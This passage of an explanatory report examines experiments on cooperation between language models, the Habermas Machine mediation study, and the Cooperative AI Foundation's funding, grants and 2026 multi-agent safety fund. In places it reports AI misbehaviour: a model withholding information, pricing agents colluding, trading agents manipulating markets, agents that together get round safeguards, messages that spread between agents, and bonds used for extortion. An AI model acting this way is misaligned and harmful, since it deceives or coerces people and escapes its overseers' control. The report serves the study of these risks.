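*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. It predicts that better reasoning makes a model more likely to do whatever the stated incentives reward, whether that is defecting or cooperating.

de Melo and colleagues found support for the second half of this prediction. They used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is each player's best move whatever the other does. An older group of models, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time, apparently because they were trying to match their partner. The newer reasoning models cooperated every time. The two groups differ in much besides reasoning, so the cause isn't certain. And the prediction doesn't explain o3, which gained nothing by withholding information.

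Other models cooperate even when the group would do better not to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a disaster wiped out everyone's savings with probability p. If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Paying is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

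The five models included some from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to prevent. Several correctly identified the strategy that would earn more but kept contributing the same amount. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its share at high risk.

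An agent with this habit would waste its principal's money. It could also look highly cooperative in a test against copies of itself, since copies that always pay an equal share meet the target exactly. In mixed groups, one player's shortfall in the final round could make an otherwise successful group fail.

People adapt their cooperation to changing partners more than language models do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, human cooperation fell from 56% with a fixed partner to 29% when partners kept changing. Google's Gemma had the largest drop of any model tested, from 93% to 88%.

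### Cooperating with strangers

The most ambitious test of adaptation was a contest at NeurIPS in 2024, which the Cooperative AI Foundation helped sponsor. It used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, and the organisers tested them in situations and with partners that the teams had not seen.

There were five kinds of scenario. Friends who preferred different pubs chose where to go, merchants haggled over fruit, and workers decided whether to join a strike. Contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. Sometimes most of the characters were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. At other times the agent was the newcomer and had to recognise and adopt the group's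 customs.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the best possible score in a scenario. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the baseline.

Every team had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it, so the contest did not test whether stronger models cooperate better. Deliberate work on cooperation did not help much either, at least without training the model. Some of the failure may have had little to do with cooperation. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes produced meaningless output, and several teams said that their agents had scored much higher in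 the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

### Helping people to agree

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known experiments on AI as a go-between. Its system is called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The group then criticises the chosen statement, and the system revises it. The researchers fine-tuned the system on people's ratings to win as much approval from the group as possible, which is close to the training method that Shah proposed.

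The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. That is a modest lead over an even split. More importantly, disagreement fell in groups that used the machine but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The researchers found the same in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's population.

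Critics question the goal of consensus more than the measured results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. A related essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), replies in effect that common ground can be looser than consensus. People may accept a statement for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing it, and a useful statement may just set out where they disagree.

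The system used a language model called Chinchilla, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) dates the experiment to April and May 2023, so today's models might well do better. But the researchers trained the system specifically to find common ground, so the study gives little evidence that models gain this skill through general progress alone.

### From games to deployed agents

Games are useful because researchers can change one thing, such as the risk of disaster or a partner's reputation, and see whether an agent responds. Games can also reveal weaknesses that matter outside the laboratory. For example, a business that knew its supplier's negotiating agent always defected in the last round could defect first.

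But a deployed agent rarely gets a list of payoffs. It has to work out from emails or contracts that there is something to gain by cooperating, and it may have to weigh its principal's instructions against everyone else's interests. Affonso did not test at scale whether a cover story changes the results, and the partners that de Melo and colleagues used followed fixed rules instead of adjusting as real partners do. Language models have also read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so their play may reflect advice from that reading. High cooperation is not always desirable either, since two pricing agents that cooperate perfectly may be colluding to keep prices high.

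Another limit is that Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, so their results don't show how the strongest current models would behave.

Given those limits, the by-product claim looks too strong for simple reciprocity. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, although the researchers had not trained them to reciprocate. Models also stopped making the mistakes that the harmony game exposed. Much of this may be a by-product of alignment work, through developers' efforts to make models helpful, rather than of raw capability. But the comment's claim covered other AI research in general, which includes alignment work.

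The claim is better supported for the harder skills, such as adjusting to changed stakes and working with strangers. Cooperation in these cases still depends heavily on who trained the model, which version it is and how the prompt describes the task. Direct work on cooperation therefore still seems worthwhile, though Yadav and colleagues' gains from a few lines of instruction suggest that some of it will be easy.

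## The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to fund direct work on cooperation. When the comment announced it in May 2021, the Center on Emerging Risk Research had already promised it $15 million. In a statement published by the foundation, the donor described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations" and supported the foundation's mission of improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. It did not specify any particular kind of research or risk. The donor is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

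### Money and people

The foundation registered as a charity in December 2022. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, it spent £2.35 million in 2023, including £1.80 million in grants to institutions, and £1.73 million in 2024, including £750,000 in such grants.

The foundation gets almost all its money from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) mentions $3.0 million from Macroscopic that year, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. That is about £2.4 million, and the foundation's total income was £2.37 million. Its reserves of £2.7 million would cover about a year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate, so it could survive a temporary gap in funding but not the permanent loss of this donor.

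The Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees in 2021: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. Only Dafoe and Hadfield remain on the board. Amodei resigned in March 2025. In May, Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, joined the board. Donnelly resigned in June, on the same day that Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined. Thore Graepel joined in October. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) credits him with co-writing two papers that launched the field.

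Horvitz was still a trustee in July 2025, but Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation* does not include him in its 2026 list of trustees. That leaves three of the comment's six authors as trustees. Kate Larson is an adviser, and Yoram Bachrach has no listed role.

### Choosing what to fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. It asks how much the work could contribute to cooperative intelligence in advanced AI, whether it would happen anyway, and whether progress in the area is feasible. These criteria can favour different work than academic prestige would. If several laboratories are racing to solve the same problem, funding one of them may change little, because another would soon find the answer.

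Neglectedness is closely related to the comment's claim that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Experiments since 2021 suggest that models now learn simple reciprocity without a charity's help, which strengthens the case for spending on harder problems, such as cooperation with strangers. But the foundation seeks improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, and nobody can predict with much confidence what AI companies will do unaided over that time.

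Research can meet all three standards and still advance harmful skills, so the foundation adopted the idea of differential progress. It wants skills that improve welfare in many settings to advance faster than skills that are also useful for deception, manipulation or threats.

One of its examples is the ability to commit, which supports both agreements and threats. Suppose a supplier can deliver goods that cost it 4 and are worth 10 to a buyer, who must pay 6 in advance. Once paid, the supplier would do better to send nothing, so a sensible buyer refuses to pay and both get 0. Now suppose the supplier deposits a bond that it loses if it doesn't deliver. If the bond is larger than 4, delivering costs less than defaulting, so the trade goes ahead and the supplier gains 2 and the buyer 4.

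The same bond can support extortion. Suppose the supplier can destroy data worth 10 to the buyer, at a cost of 4 to itself, and demands 6 to leave the data alone. The buyer can normally ignore the demand, since the supplier would only lose money by carrying out the threat. But if the supplier forfeits a bond larger than 4 unless it carries out the threat, the buyer has reason to believe the threat and pay. The supplier then gains 6, all at the buyer's expense. If the buyer refuses anyway and the supplier destroys the data, they lose 14 between them.

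The bond must exceed 4 in both cases, so a funder can't tell from the device itself whether it will do good. Requiring the other party's consent would rule out the threat, but someone else could later copy the technique without that requirement. Funders can therefore judge particular designs in advance better than they can judge commitment as a general ability.

The foundation doesn't appear to have solved this problem. It funds Sophia Hatz's project on measuring coercive capabilities, which starts from the fact that some of these capabilities also make commitments more credible. The foundation's research agenda includes both building trust between agents and limiting their power to commit. The foundation also considers whether each PhD fellowship proposal might contribute to more dangerous systems, although applicants have a reason to play down that risk.

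### Grants and fellowships

The foundation's first large grant, of $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab works on game theory suited to advanced AI agents, focusing on achieving cooperation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the Center on Emerging Risk Research was to provide another $3 million.

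The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) describes later grants on a wide range of subjects. Stanford researchers received $500,000 to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. A team at the University of Washington and Berkeley received $450,000 to study negotiation, deception and other social skills in language models. Ariel Procaccia at Harvard received about $233,000 to work out how an AI system could serve a whole group, for example by treating its members' preferences as votes on what the system does. Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn received €172,000 to study when agents learn to cooperate without their designers intending it, a question directly relevant to the comment's by-product claim.

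Newer projects deal with both the benefits and the dangers of AI for human cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave another Harvard team about $214,000 to build tools for negotiators in humanitarian crises and test them with working negotiators. It also paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between AI agents might threaten international peace.

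The field is small, and three of the foundation's seven current advisers, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have led or co-led projects it funded. A committee that includes outside advisers recommends which applications to accept, and the trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000.

A new grant process in 2024 attracted just over 350 applications. The foundation funded three, for a total of £657,000, and asked for revisions to two more. Researchers must have spent a lot of time on the rest. For 2025, the foundation described its scope more precisely and invited only the strongest applicants to write a full proposal.

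The Cooperative AI Foundation launched its PhD fellowships in autumn 2024. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applications and fully funded eight of them. For 2026 it chose 14 from 240. In *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the foundation promised the highest-ranked fellows up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses, for up to three years.

The terms for 2027 are much less generous. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, new fellows get no living stipend or help with tuition. Each year they get $7,000 for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, along with small equipment grants and access to the foundation's events. One $40,000 stipend would pay for five of these packages. Because the new fellowships don't cover living costs or tuition, they will probably do more to influence what existing students study than to bring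 in students who lack funding.

### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by its research director, Lewis Hammond, and 43 co-authors, including Hadfield and Larson. They argue that developers test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact widely, and that making each one safe is not enough. Errors tolerable in one system can compound as they pass through a network, and a group of agents may be able to do things that no member could do alone.

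*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures into three types, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. The models trained on American and Indian driving rules did so because one moved right for an emergency vehicle and the other left.
- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would benefit some of them at nobody's expense. Besides wars and lawsuits, this includes the exhaustion of a shared resource, as when rival fishing fleets take so much that all of them end up with smaller catches.
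- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations seem to have done.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents deceive or misjudge others who know less or more than they do | Trading agents learn to manipulate financial markets |
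| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group | Falsehoods and bias spread through networks of AI systems |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour | Cooperation fails to evolve among language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in feedback loops | The Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed |
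| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or can make credible threats | Dead Hand, the Soviet nuclear system |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack | Models that are safe separately get round safeguards together |
| Multi-agent security | Interacting agents give attackers new targets and methods | A malicious message infects one agent after another |

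The evidence shows that such failures are possible but gives little indication of how common they will be. For example, the driving experiment used GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2025, and the researchers deliberately trained the two copies on clashing rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. The recommendation that follows most directly is to test how agents interact before deploying them in large numbers.

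### From promoting cooperation to preventing harm

In June 2026 the foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents acting for different people or organisations interact. The partners in the fund are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The fund's maximum is more than ten times the £657,000 the foundation awarded in new grants in 2024.

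The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets four priorities: building realistic test environments; studying how networks of agents fail; strengthening systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and developing ways to oversee and control large groups of agents. Individual grants can reach $1 million.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* uses a stricter version of neglectedness as one of its selection criteria. A problem meets it if a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. For example, a company has good reason to stop its own agents from interfering with each other, but much less reason to study the harm they might do together with a competitor's agents.

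Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the company has spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. This partly supports the comment's view that interaction between AI systems needed separate attention. Google DeepMind has an interest in the results, since it builds such systems and employs two of the foundation's five trustees, Dafoe and Graepel. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, but all the partners consider them.

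Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of late October, nor did its website as of late November.

The foundation's policy work also focuses on preventing harm. The foundation says that later drafts of the European Union's code of practice for AI included most of the additions it proposed on multi-agent risks. Its *New Memo*, based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, recommends standard identifiers for agents, tests of how they interact, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

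The emphasis has moved a long way towards preventing harm. The 2025 report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of interacting agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites the 2021 comment for the opportunities and the 2025 report for the risks, but offers money for work on the risks. The foundation still uses its original mission statement, but its *Chief Executive Officer*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes the mission as ensuring that people can "understand and control" how far AI systems cooperate, which allows for reducing cooperation as well as increasing it.

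The foundation has changed less than the new fund alone would suggest. Public safety was already one of the charity's legal purposes, and differential progress reflects an early concern with misuse. The work on identity, reputation and commitment could also help agents make beneficial agreements. Several of the 2026 PhD fellows study consensus-building or group deliberation, and the humanitarian negotiation project runs until 2027.

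The foundation's direction may change again. According to the advertisement, AI agents are entering society much sooner than expected, and even the foundation's understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to change. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the foundation chose Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to start as CEO in October 2026. The foundation plans to revise its research priorities in 2027.
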